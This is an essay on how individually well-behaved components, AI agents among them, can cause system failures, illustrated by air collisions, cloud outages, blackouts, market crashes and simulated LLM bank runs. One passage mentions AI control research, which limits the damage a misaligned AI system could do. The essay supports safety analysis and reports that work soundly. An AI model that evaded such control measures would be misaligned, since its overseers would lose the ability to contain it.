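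Either instruction would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The BFU found that even the controller's late order would have been enough had TCAS not intervened. It found no sign of a TCAS malfunction and no technical defect in either aircraft. TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The designers had added these conditions so that frequent reversals would not make pilots distrust the system. Because both aircraft were descending together, the conditions were never met.

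In STAMP's terms, two controllers shared one process and neither had information about the other's actions. The air traffic controller in Zurich believed that the Boeing was still flying level, because TCAS had no automatic link to send its advice to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he missed the message while another aircraft was calling on a different frequency. His order to descend came at least a minute too late to keep the required distance, so it was an unsafe command of the third type. The TCAS order to climb was safe, but the other aircraft's crew did not follow it.

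The rules were unclear about which instruction took priority. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, and it later asked for an automatic link to the ground.

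Even so, there were failures. The controller was working alone at two workstations because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

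These failures explain why two aircraft came so close together, but not why two adequate rescues cancelled each other out. That required only that both start at nearly the same time. Überlingen is therefore a mixed case, because an unsafe division of authority turned an emergency created by failures into a collision.

### The address records that disappeared

Amazon's outage of October 2025 involved less human error and much more automation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a computer looks up the database's name in an address record. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how automated programs left this record empty for a region centred on Northern Virginia.

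One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for the addresses. Another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so that the others could carry on if one stopped. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.

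Suppose the first Enactor started to apply plan 100, which was then the newest, and ran into unusual delays. (The plan numbers are invented, but the order of events is real.) The Planner continued to write plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 140 everywhere. As the second Enactor began to delete old plans, the first one reached the database's record and replaced plan 140 with plan 100. Its check had been correct at the time, but was now out of date. The second Enactor then deleted plan 100 because it was so old, which removed all the addresses and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

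The first Enactor issued its command too late, and the second issued a dangerous one that deleted a plan in use. Both acted on information that no longer matched the record. The backup Enactors had made the system more robust against a breakdown, but the conflict could not have arisen with only one Enactor.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records by hand after about two and a half hours. The service that rents out virtual servers did not recover when the database did. Its management program had lost its leases on a large number of machines, and there were so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added more work to the queue, which caused more timeouts. AWS had no established procedure for stopping this cycle. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program.

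Later, automatic health checks began to remove working equipment because some new servers did not yet have their network settings. Engineers switched off the automatic removal to restore capacity. The disruption lasted over 14 hours. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that it took the messaging service Signal offline for hours. People could still stop the automation, and AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

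AWS blames the outage on a "latent defect", specifically a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The Enactor did its job if its specification required only one check at the start, but it failed if the specification required that an old plan never replace a newer one. AWS plainly wanted to prevent such replacements, so the outage is weaker evidence than Überlingen that harm can occur when every program does what its operator intends.

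### Does the fault just move to the designer?

After any accident, someone can write down the requirement that would have prevented it. The lander's software should have ignored signals from unfolding legs, and the Enactor should have checked again before replacing a plan. A sceptic can therefore argue that if every component behaved as designed, the designers made the mistake, and that they are components of the socio-technical system too.

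Much of this is right, and Leveson does not really dispute it. Leveson and Thomas trace such accidents to flaws in the engineering process. Whether something counts as a failure also depends on the requirements, so a designer could make failure impossible by requiring nothing. In some of their examples, a component did fail. In the Boeing 787 battery incidents of 2013, for instance, a malfunctioning battery also cut the power to the equipment that should have cleared the smoke. Leveson does point out that the software met all its requirements and that those requirements were unsafe.

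Investigators also have no obvious place to stop looking for faults. After American fighters shot down American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the accident investigation identified 130 factors. The press coverage of Überlingen shows how the causes blamed for an accident depend on where one stops. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* described the collision as mainly the result of human error, while the BFU also named the management of air traffic control and the contradictory rules as causes. For this reason, Leveson rejects the idea of a single root cause.

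Still, a flaw in the overall design differs from a misaligned component, even if people are to blame for both. A misaligned AI system departs from a prior intention, so testers can in principle catch it by comparing its conduct with that intention. When the overall design is flawed, every component may pass this test. Making the components more obedient does not help, because they are already following their instructions. Someone has to notice that the instructions conflict and then change them, or change who has the final say.

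The two accidents do not support a stronger conclusion than this, because neither was a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test: a single actor could have prevented each. The collision would not have happened if the Tupolev's crew had climbed, and one more check in the Enactors' program could have prevented the outage. Even so, a component can be the easiest place to fix a problem without being misaligned.

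### Looking for unsafe commands in advance

In practice, analysts can answer the charge of hindsight by finding such flaws before anything goes wrong. Leveson's method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, identifying the unsafe commands, and working out how each could come about.

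The analysis of Amazon's address system might begin with the loss of access to the database and the hazard of an empty record. The diagram would show the Planner and three Enactors acting on the same record. The analyst would then ask when each command would be dangerous. Deleting an old plan is dangerous if the record still uses it. An Enactor might do this because it checks only the plan's age, even though another Enactor might have just applied that plan. The designers could then forbid the deletion of any plan in use, even if the analyst had not predicted the delay that set off the real outage.

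That is easy to write once the answer is known. Leveson and Thomas offer better evidence. They report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts had not heard about a real accident in the system they were studying, and only STPA found its cause. These results are impressive if they hold up, but they come from the people who developed and teach the method. STPA also considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so engineers must still decide which of the many scenarios matter.

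Google has adopted the approach for its software. In a 2024 USENIX article, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe a shift from preventing individual failures to managing interactions between components. Google uses STPA to look for hazards and a companion method, CAST, to study incidents, including one in which Google Maps showed the wrong names for cities.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) brings the method to AI safety. Mylius observes that the leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. The paper starts from an existing sketch of a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to use) and applies STPA to the same threat and scenario. This produced a list of unsafe control actions and showed that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis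 might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures.

The safety case came from research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. Mylius's results therefore show that STPA can be applied to AI, but not whether it would catch harmful interactions among aligned systems. STPA should be able to look for such interactions, because it does not require a misaligned component.

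It does require someone who can draw the whole control structure and has the authority to change it. AWS could do both for its address system because it owned every part. In Washington, the ferry operator did not control the anti-theft devices and the rental company did not control the ships, so even a careful analysis by either could easily have left out the other.

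## How stable parts can make an unstable whole

After the loss of the Mars lander, engineers could identify a requirement that should have been written differently. Other systems become unstable even though every part is well designed, because the parts affect one another too strongly. Simple mathematics can show how strong these effects can be before the system becomes unstable.

### Two parts that settle down alone

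Imagine two tables of diners in a small restaurant. Let x be how far the noise at the first table is above its usual level, and let y be the same for the second table. A table that gets loud soon quietens down, but people also raise their voices to be heard over the other table. If x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change, then:

x′ = −x + ay

y′ = −y + ax

The terms −x and −y represent each table's tendency to quiet down, and a measures how strongly each table responds to the other. If a = 0, neither table responds to the other, and any outburst dies away.

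Suppose both tables are one unit too loud. With a = 0.5, the noise at each table changes at a rate of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it falls. With a = 1.5, the rate is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so it rises, and the louder the tables get, the faster it rises. Adding the two equations gives the general rule:

(x + y)′ = (a − 1)(x + y)

The total noise therefore shrinks if a is below 1 and grows without limit if a is above 1. In a real restaurant people can only shout so loudly, so the equations describe how the noise starts to grow but not the level it finally reaches.

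Testing each table alone in an empty restaurant would reveal no problem, because a table on its own quietens equally well whatever the value of a. Together, the two tables also recover more slowly as a approaches 1. At a = 0.9, their total noise takes ten times as long to fade as it would if they ignored each other.

### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May asked the same question about ecosystems with hundreds of species. Many ecologists then believed that complexity made an ecosystem more stable. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) cites Robert MacArthur's 1955 observation that food webs are more stable when energy has more routes through them. But in 1970 Gardner and Ashby ran computer simulations in which stability depended on how densely the parts were connected, and May turned this result into a general rule.

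May imagined S species close to a balance point, where their numbers hold steady. Each species would return to balance by itself at a rate of 1. Any one species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random numbers that average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. If S is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is above 1.

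The square root appears because the effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about SC others, some pushing its numbers up and some down. The sum of n random pushes of size s is typically about s√n, so the left side is roughly the total push on one species. The 1 on the right is how strongly that species returns to balance.

When C = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the left side for 100 parts is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, so the system is stable. For 400 parts, it is 0.2 × √40, or about 1.26, so the system is unstable. The limit is 250 parts. The larger system is unstable because it has more links. Each part still settles down by itself as well as before, and a typical link is no stronger.

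If all the effects push in the same direction, as they do between the two tables, they add up to about s × SC instead of partly cancelling. With the same numbers, the limit then drops to only about 50 parts. This case is more relevant to components that copy one another, as AI agents sometimes do.

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against the assumption that a bigger network absorbs shocks more easily. May's counterexample refutes that assumption by proving that stable parts can form an unstable whole, and it gives a condition under which they will. It does not show how often real systems meet the condition. May knew that many large ecosystems last, and wanted ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep them stable. "Unstable" here means only that small disturbances grow. The species might then die out,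 rise and fall in cycles, or settle at a new balance.

### Why large systems can be stable anyway

Most people who have replied to May point out that real networks aren't random. In a food web, for example, a predator benefits from its prey while the prey suffers from the predator. If the second table in the restaurant responded to noise by going quiet, a rise in x would lower y, which would bring x back down. The pair would then settle however strong the link was.

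Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how May's limit changes when the effects two species have on each other are correlated. Their condition for stability is s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is that correlation. Between predators and prey ρ is negative, which raises the limit. With C = 0.1 and s = 0.5, a random network reaches the limit at 40 species, but a network of predators and prey reaches it only at 304. If the two effects tend to have the same sign, ρ is positive and the limit falls.

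Structure can therefore make a network either more or less stable. According to *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of this research, the limit is also lower when some species have many more links than others. This is a concern for any network built around a few hubs.

May also assumed that all parts respond equally fast. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) calls this highly unlikely in any complex system, whether its parts are species or banks, and argues that differences in speed can keep such a system stable. The links may also weaken as a network grows. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) reports that species in more diverse communities of microbes interact less strongly, so s falls as S rises. The same review describes how to build stable model ecosystems by starting with a large pool of species and letting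 some die out until the rest can live together.

Thorne asks what keeps a particular network stable, rather than what happens in a typical random one. Thorne splits the interaction between each pair of species into an even exchange, in which one gains what the other loses, and the remaining imbalance. In the simplest version of the analysis, even exchanges don't cause instability, however strong they are. The network is certain to be stable if the combined imbalances are too weak to overcome the self-damping of the least damped species.

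These replies greatly weaken any argument that a society must become unstable as it adds and connects more AI agents. People design markets and power grids to be stable, and they change the rules when something goes wrong. But much of this protection comes from past failures, just as model ecosystems become stable through extinctions. Old connections have therefore had some testing that new ones have not. Applying May's condition to a real economy also requires estimates of C and s, which can change when firms adopt new tools.

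### When each failure causes more failures

May's condition concerns small disturbances to parts that all keep working. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or choice makes the next more likely. For example, power stations can shut down one after another, or some investors' forced sales can lower prices and force others to sell.

Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R more, which lead to R², and so on. Call the expected total T. It consists of the first failure plus R others, each of which starts a cascade of expected size T:

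T = 1 + RT, so T = 1 / (1 − R)

The expected total is 2 failures if R = 0.5, 10 if R = 0.9 and 100 if R = 0.99. If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies because the sum 1 + R + R² + … grows without limit, and the cascade can continue until nothing is left that can fail.

Small errors in measuring R therefore matter a great deal when R is close to 1. A good record is also weak evidence of stability, because most cascades are small even when the average is large. If each failure has a small, independent chance of spreading to each of many components, about 37% of initial failures cause no others at R = 0.99. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out by chance. The formula also treats R as fixed, but operators may lower it by stepping in, and growing strain on the system may raise it.

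A cascade can also pass back and forth between two networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it powers stop, and the other stations those servers control shut down too. In the example, one failed station eventually blacks out more than half the system.

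Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out when this happens in random networks. A single network falls apart if its points have fewer than one link each on average. Two networks that depend on each other both collapse if the average is below 2.445. Two networks averaging two links per point would therefore each hold together alone, but would collapse if each needed the other. Having a few points with many links makes a single network more robust to random failures but interdependent networks more fragile. Like May's, these results are about model networks. Real networks may have backup supplies that let a server run through a power cut.

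### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascading failure cut off electricity to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The official investigation, by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, is summarised in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The experts called the blackout the first of its kind because excessively high voltage caused it.

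Power grids carry reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing reactive power that day. Each plant had protective relays to disconnect it if the voltage threatened its equipment. But a plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours, whose relays may then disconnect them too.

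The voltage was vulnerable partly because of how operators had responded when power twice began to oscillate across the grid in the half hour before the blackout. They stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, both of which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, while the voltage was low. Staff had to switch these back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

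Over the next 48 seconds, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this drop reduced the reactive power the plants absorbed by about 100 megavars. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected. It had been carrying 355 megawatts from wind and solar plants and absorbing another 165 megavars.

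Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and within about a second another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its ordinary power lines to France and Morocco, and the whole grid collapsed within seconds. The growing losses suggest a cascade with R above 1, but they do not measure R, because rooftop solar panels were also disconnecting and lightly loaded lines were raising the voltage.

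The final report shows that some components followed their rules and others did not:

| Component | What it did | Did it follow its rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Absorbed less as their output fell | Yes |
| Automatic load shedding | Cut off customers to balance supply and demand | Yes |
| Several large conventional generators | Absorbed less reactive power than required | No, unless they had exemptions |
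| Plants with relay thresholds below the legal limit | Disconnected too early | No |
| Plants with no fault records | Disconnected | Unknown |

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some relays disconnected their plants instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage peak pass. The Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, and the trade publication Digital Substation counts at least ten. Nobody can give a complete count. The panel, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026), explains that the owners of some plants had no records showing why their plants disconnected.

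Even a plant that followed the rules could have contributed to the cascade. Spanish rules sometimes allowed the main 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, although the standard limit elsewhere in Europe was 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its limits while relays that complied with the rules were disconnecting plants or about to do so. The panel accordingly described many protection settings as either breaking the requirements or "not aligned with system needs".

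It remains disputed whether the blackout would have happened if everyone had followed the rules. Red Eléctrica, which has an interest in the answer, points to simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the grid survived if the conventional generators absorbed more reactive power. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator has opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power plants, but says these don't in themselves establish who caused the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, puts more weight on how the grid was run. It notes that fewer plants able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

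Red Eléctrica also says that the grid met the usual safety standard, which is to survive any single failure, and that the nine disconnections went far beyond it. Nine independent failures at once would be extraordinarily unlikely, but in a cascade one failure can cause the other eight, so this defence is weaker than it sounds. Albustami and Taha propose checking for cascades by calculating whether each possible event would push the voltage at other plants past their relays' thresholds. In tests on simulated grids, including one that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout, the method flagged every event that caused a second plant to disconnect before slower controls could respond.

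The blackout is therefore a mixed case, like the collision over Überlingen, and the relays involved were far simpler than AI agents. The automatic defences failed to stop the runaway because their designers had prepared for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. The loss of control was temporary. Engineers restarted the grid region by region and had restored both countries' transmission networks by about four the next morning.

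### A new road that makes every trip longer

A system can also settle into a stable state that is bad for everyone in it. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow down every driver in it.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, and can go through either town A or town B:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | Number of cars ÷ 100 |
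| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | Number of cars ÷ 100 |

When 2,000 drivers take each of the two routes, every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

Now the government builds a road from A to B so fast that its travel time is practically zero. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A, across to B and on to End, which takes about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Even if all 4,000 drivers take the road from Start to A, it takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. Likewise, the road from B to End takes at most 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road from A. So everyone uses the new road, and every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

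A driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes. All 4,000 would be better off if they agreed to ignore the new road, but each could then save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement. If every driver had an aligned AI assistant that found the fastest route, the result would be the same. Each driver would get the best route available given what the others do, but every trip would take 15 minutes longer than it did before the new road opened.

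The paradox depends on how many people are driving. With only 2,000 drivers, the new road would shorten every trip from 55 minutes to 40. Mathematicians have proved that when there are many drivers and travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, the average trip can be at most a third longer than under the best possible plan. The harm can be much greater on roads where delays grow more steeply. The government can undo the harm by closing the new road, which would return every trip to 65 minutes. Traffic has sometimes improved after a city closed a major road, and researchers have used the paradox to explain why.

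## Markets run by automated traders

In a financial market, every sale can lower the price. Someone who sells because the price has fallen can push it down further, which gives other traders a reason to sell too. Automated trading speeds up this feedback loop. It also makes the loop more regular, because a program applies the same rule every time.

### How one sale leads to the next

Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100. It bought them with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its investors' own money, called equity. The fund always holds assets worth ten times its equity.

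If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99. The fund still owes 90, so its equity is now 9, and its rule allows only 90 in assets. It has to sell 9 in assets and use the money to repay debt.

Now suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling 9 units lowers it by another 0.45%, which makes the fund sell about 4 more, which lowers the price again. Each fall is 0.45 times the one before, so:

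Total fall = 1% / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8%

This is the cascade formula with price falls in place of failures. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.12% instead, each fall is 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 times the one before, and the total keeps growing. The total settles only if each unit sold lowers the price by less than about 0.11%.

The calculation is a first-order approximation because it assumes the fund stays the same size. In fact, the fund shrinks with each sale and has less to sell the next time. Recalculating the fund's size after each sale gives a total price fall of about 1.75% in the first case. In the second case, the falls eventually die out, but only after the price has dropped by about 6% and the fund has shrunk by nearly half.

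Economists call such forced selling at low prices a fire sale. One fund rarely moves a market this much, but a hundred small funds following the same rule can have the same effect. The rule is prudent because it keeps each fund from owing too much. An AI agent that carried it out perfectly would be aligned but would still make the fall in prices worse.

Trading by formula has caused trouble before. Kohli (2026) writes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas for selling as prices fell. On 19 October, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. In August 2007, funds that traded by mathematical models held similar positions and sold them at the same time.

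### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented runaway episode among trading programs lasted about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European government debt. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The value of orders to buy it had fallen by more than half since the morning.

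At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which the company used people and programs that also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

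High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts and began to sell. With few other buyers, they traded largely with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

All this trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund company's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, a program with a 9% target goes from selling 900 contracts a minute to selling 2,700. The program's designers had used volume to measure how much the market could absorb. That measure failed here because volume rises whether new buyers arrive or traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

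The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared and the price soon began to recover, although the mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause worked without anyone switching off the program or knowing what it was doing.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved sharply, in case the data were wrong. When these programs stopped, few serious offers to buy or sell some shares were left. A few shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Most prices were reasonable again by 3:00. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier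 price, but an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) compares high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour over the three days before. Their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, even though a single seller was putting more pressure on the market than any had earlier in the week. This is good evidence that components can contribute to a runaway episode without breaking down or doing anything unusual.

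### The manipulator in the market

For five years, no individual seemed to be to blame for the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his family's home in west London. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. Large fake sell orders make other traders expect a lower price. Sarao's program kept moving his fake sell orders to stay a little above the market price. According to prosecutors, they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

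Sarao misused his program, so the flash crash was not an accident among honest traders. But the program did exactly what he wanted, so it was not misaligned. The case can therefore still support the claim that control may be lost without misalignment, though it cannot show what would happen if everyone involved also obeyed the law.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. Their simulation produces a similar crash from a large sell order in a weak market, with no spoofing. Sarao had also turned off his spoofing program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. If they are right, the official account of 2010 was incomplete but correct about the main mechanism.

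Even so, the crash is an imperfect example of structural risk. The mutual fund company could probably have prevented it by giving its program a minimum price. The program also arguably didn't do what the company intended, since the company surely didn't want to sell into a collapse. Like the booksellers' programs on Amazon, it followed its instructions but served its operator's purpose badly.

### Bank runs among AI agents

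The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. AI agents based on language models can reason about what other traders will do. This might help them avoid a crash, but it can also give them an incentive to leave the market first.

Suppose a bank has lent out 100 in deposits. It will collect 110 if it waits for the loans to be repaid, but only 85 if it sells them today. If every depositor waits, the bank can repay them all with interest. If they all ask for their money now, it can repay only the first 85. Each depositor should therefore stay if they expect the others to stay, but withdraw if they expect the others to withdraw, even if the loans are sound.

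*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes an experiment called FRAIL, in which AI agents play three games. In the bank run, fifteen agents each have a deposit they can withdraw in any of twelve rounds, and the bank must sell assets at a discount when it runs out of cash. In the debt game, eight lenders whose loans fall due at different times decide whether to renew them or demand repayment. In the crowdfunding game, fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen units.

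In the basic version of each game, agents saw their own position and the public accounts from the previous round but could not communicate. Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models, for 35 runs per game. The bank failed in 77% of its runs and the borrower in 83%. Nobody had told any agent to cause trouble, and both the bank and the borrower would have survived if the agents had stayed. The crowdfunding project failed in only 23% of its runs, probably because investors who hesitated did not damage the project for everyone else.

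Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding promises. In one version, the bank, borrower or project founder could pay agents to stay. In another, it could ask them to sign an unpaid agreement. In the third, the agents could form a coalition of their own, which they could leave only after giving notice. The number of failures in 35 runs fell in every case:

| | Bank run | Debt | Crowdfunding |
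|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| Paid promises | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Unpaid agreement | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Coalition of participants | 9 | 15 | 5 |

With coalitions, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%, partly because the software prevented members from withdrawing while they belonged to a coalition. But the coalitions also seem to have reassured outsiders. Agents who had not joined put their probability of withdrawing at around 20%, while in the basic version the average rose toward 53%.

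Success depended heavily on timing. In the debt game, 26 of the 29 failures in runs without promises came before the borrower's first assets had matured. When agents committed more than 45% of the total within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Paying for promises was less effective in the bank and debt games, partly because the payments added to what the bank or borrower owed.

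FRAIL comes closer than the flash crash to testing the claim about aligned systems. Each agent tried to protect its own money, as a depositor would presumably want, and together they destroyed banks that could have repaid everyone. But some of the agents may have judged badly. In the basic bank game, the bank survived all five runs with DeepSeek's agents and failed every run with either GPT model, Claude Sonnet or GLM. The outcome can therefore depend on the choice of model as well as the rules of the game. The remedy, coalitions, failed only with the two GPT models, in nine of their ten runs.

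The failure rates do not indicate how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the games near the point where agents' choices decide the outcome. A model that fails five times out of five may also have a lower true failure rate, since a model with a 60% rate would do this about 8% of the time. And because every agent in a run used the same model, the results do not show what a mixture of models would do.

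The way agents gave their answers may also have encouraged bank runs. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing rather than making the choice itself, and the software then drew its action at random. An agent that gave just a 5% chance in each of twelve rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. Fu and colleagues also tested easier and harder financial conditions with four of the models. Even in the easier conditions, the bank survived only 3 of 20 simulations without promises, so at least the basic result does not depend on one set of financial conditions.

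### AI agents managing people's savings

Kohli's model covers the investing of people's savings, a more ordinary case than a bank run, where waiting can mean losing everything. Thousands of simulated clients each have an AI agent that forms an opinion about 20 shares, checks the risk and trades. The agents' trades move prices, which affect the next risk check. Kohli based the underlying share returns on real data from 1990 to 2022.

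Many of the agents follow protective rules. Half of them sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's investment in shares after a loss of more than 15%. Both rules make sense for the client. Kohli finds that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' own trading lowers the market over five days by 1.4% when AI manages 5% of the market, and by 2.2% when it manages 15%. These falls are about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that holds the same opinions but reviews each client once a month.

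The obvious remedy would be to use a wider range of AI models. Kohli calculates that a market's worth of AI-managed clients has only about as many independent opinions as two investors:

N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of an agent's opinion that reflects the individual client, ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H measures how concentrated the providers are. H is 1 if one company has all the customers and close to 0 if many companies each have a few. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the concentration among consumer chatbot providers, N is about 2. Even with infinitely many providers of equal size, N would rise only to about 3.5, because different models make similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that such shared behaviour increased with the models' ability, while having the same provider made no significant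 difference.

Surprisingly, increasing the number of providers did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulations, but changing the protective rules did:

| Measure | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of a dominant one | About 0% |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
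| Capping AI trading after it passes a set level | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the protective rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Agents' opinions about companies mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers the same company, its shares become expensive and others become cheap, but the market as a whole need not fall. The protective rules, however, make agents sell shares in general, and at the same moment. Varying the rules' settings between agents spreads out the selling while still protecting every client.

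Having more providers does limit the damage when one model has a flaw. In the simulation, misleading information fed to a provider with 80% of the clients lowered the market by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider had 10% of them. Regulators worried about a compromised model should therefore want more providers, but to address a general sell-off they should look at the rules.

The model gives less support to fears of a runaway market. Selling twice as much usually moves prices by less than twice as much, so each round of Kohli's loop tends to be weaker than the last. Within the range of AI adoption that Kohli considers realistic, the market never became explosive. In a harsher version, where price falls were proportional to sales and all clients had protective rules, the loop gain reached only 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the fund with borrowed money. This means the feedback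 adds about 6% to an initial fall. Most of the danger therefore comes from many agents selling at once, rather than from each sale causing another.

Simultaneous selling could still do a lot of damage in a fast crash. Kohli replayed past crises with 10% of the market under AI management. In 2020, the agents deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the fall about 1.5 points smaller, because they had sold early and started buying again before the bottom. Regulators could easily miss this risk, because the market's everyday volatility barely changed. Kohli proposes that they instead track the combined trades of all AI agents, which forecast the worst selling much better than the concentration of providers did.

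These results come from a simulation, and there are no data yet on AI-managed trading at this scale. Kohli's agents follow equations and aren't language models. The model also leaves out traders who might profit by buying when the agents are forced to sell. Such traders could calm the market, or they could make things worse by selling ahead of the agents. So the ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the exact percentages.

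### When people cannot understand the traders

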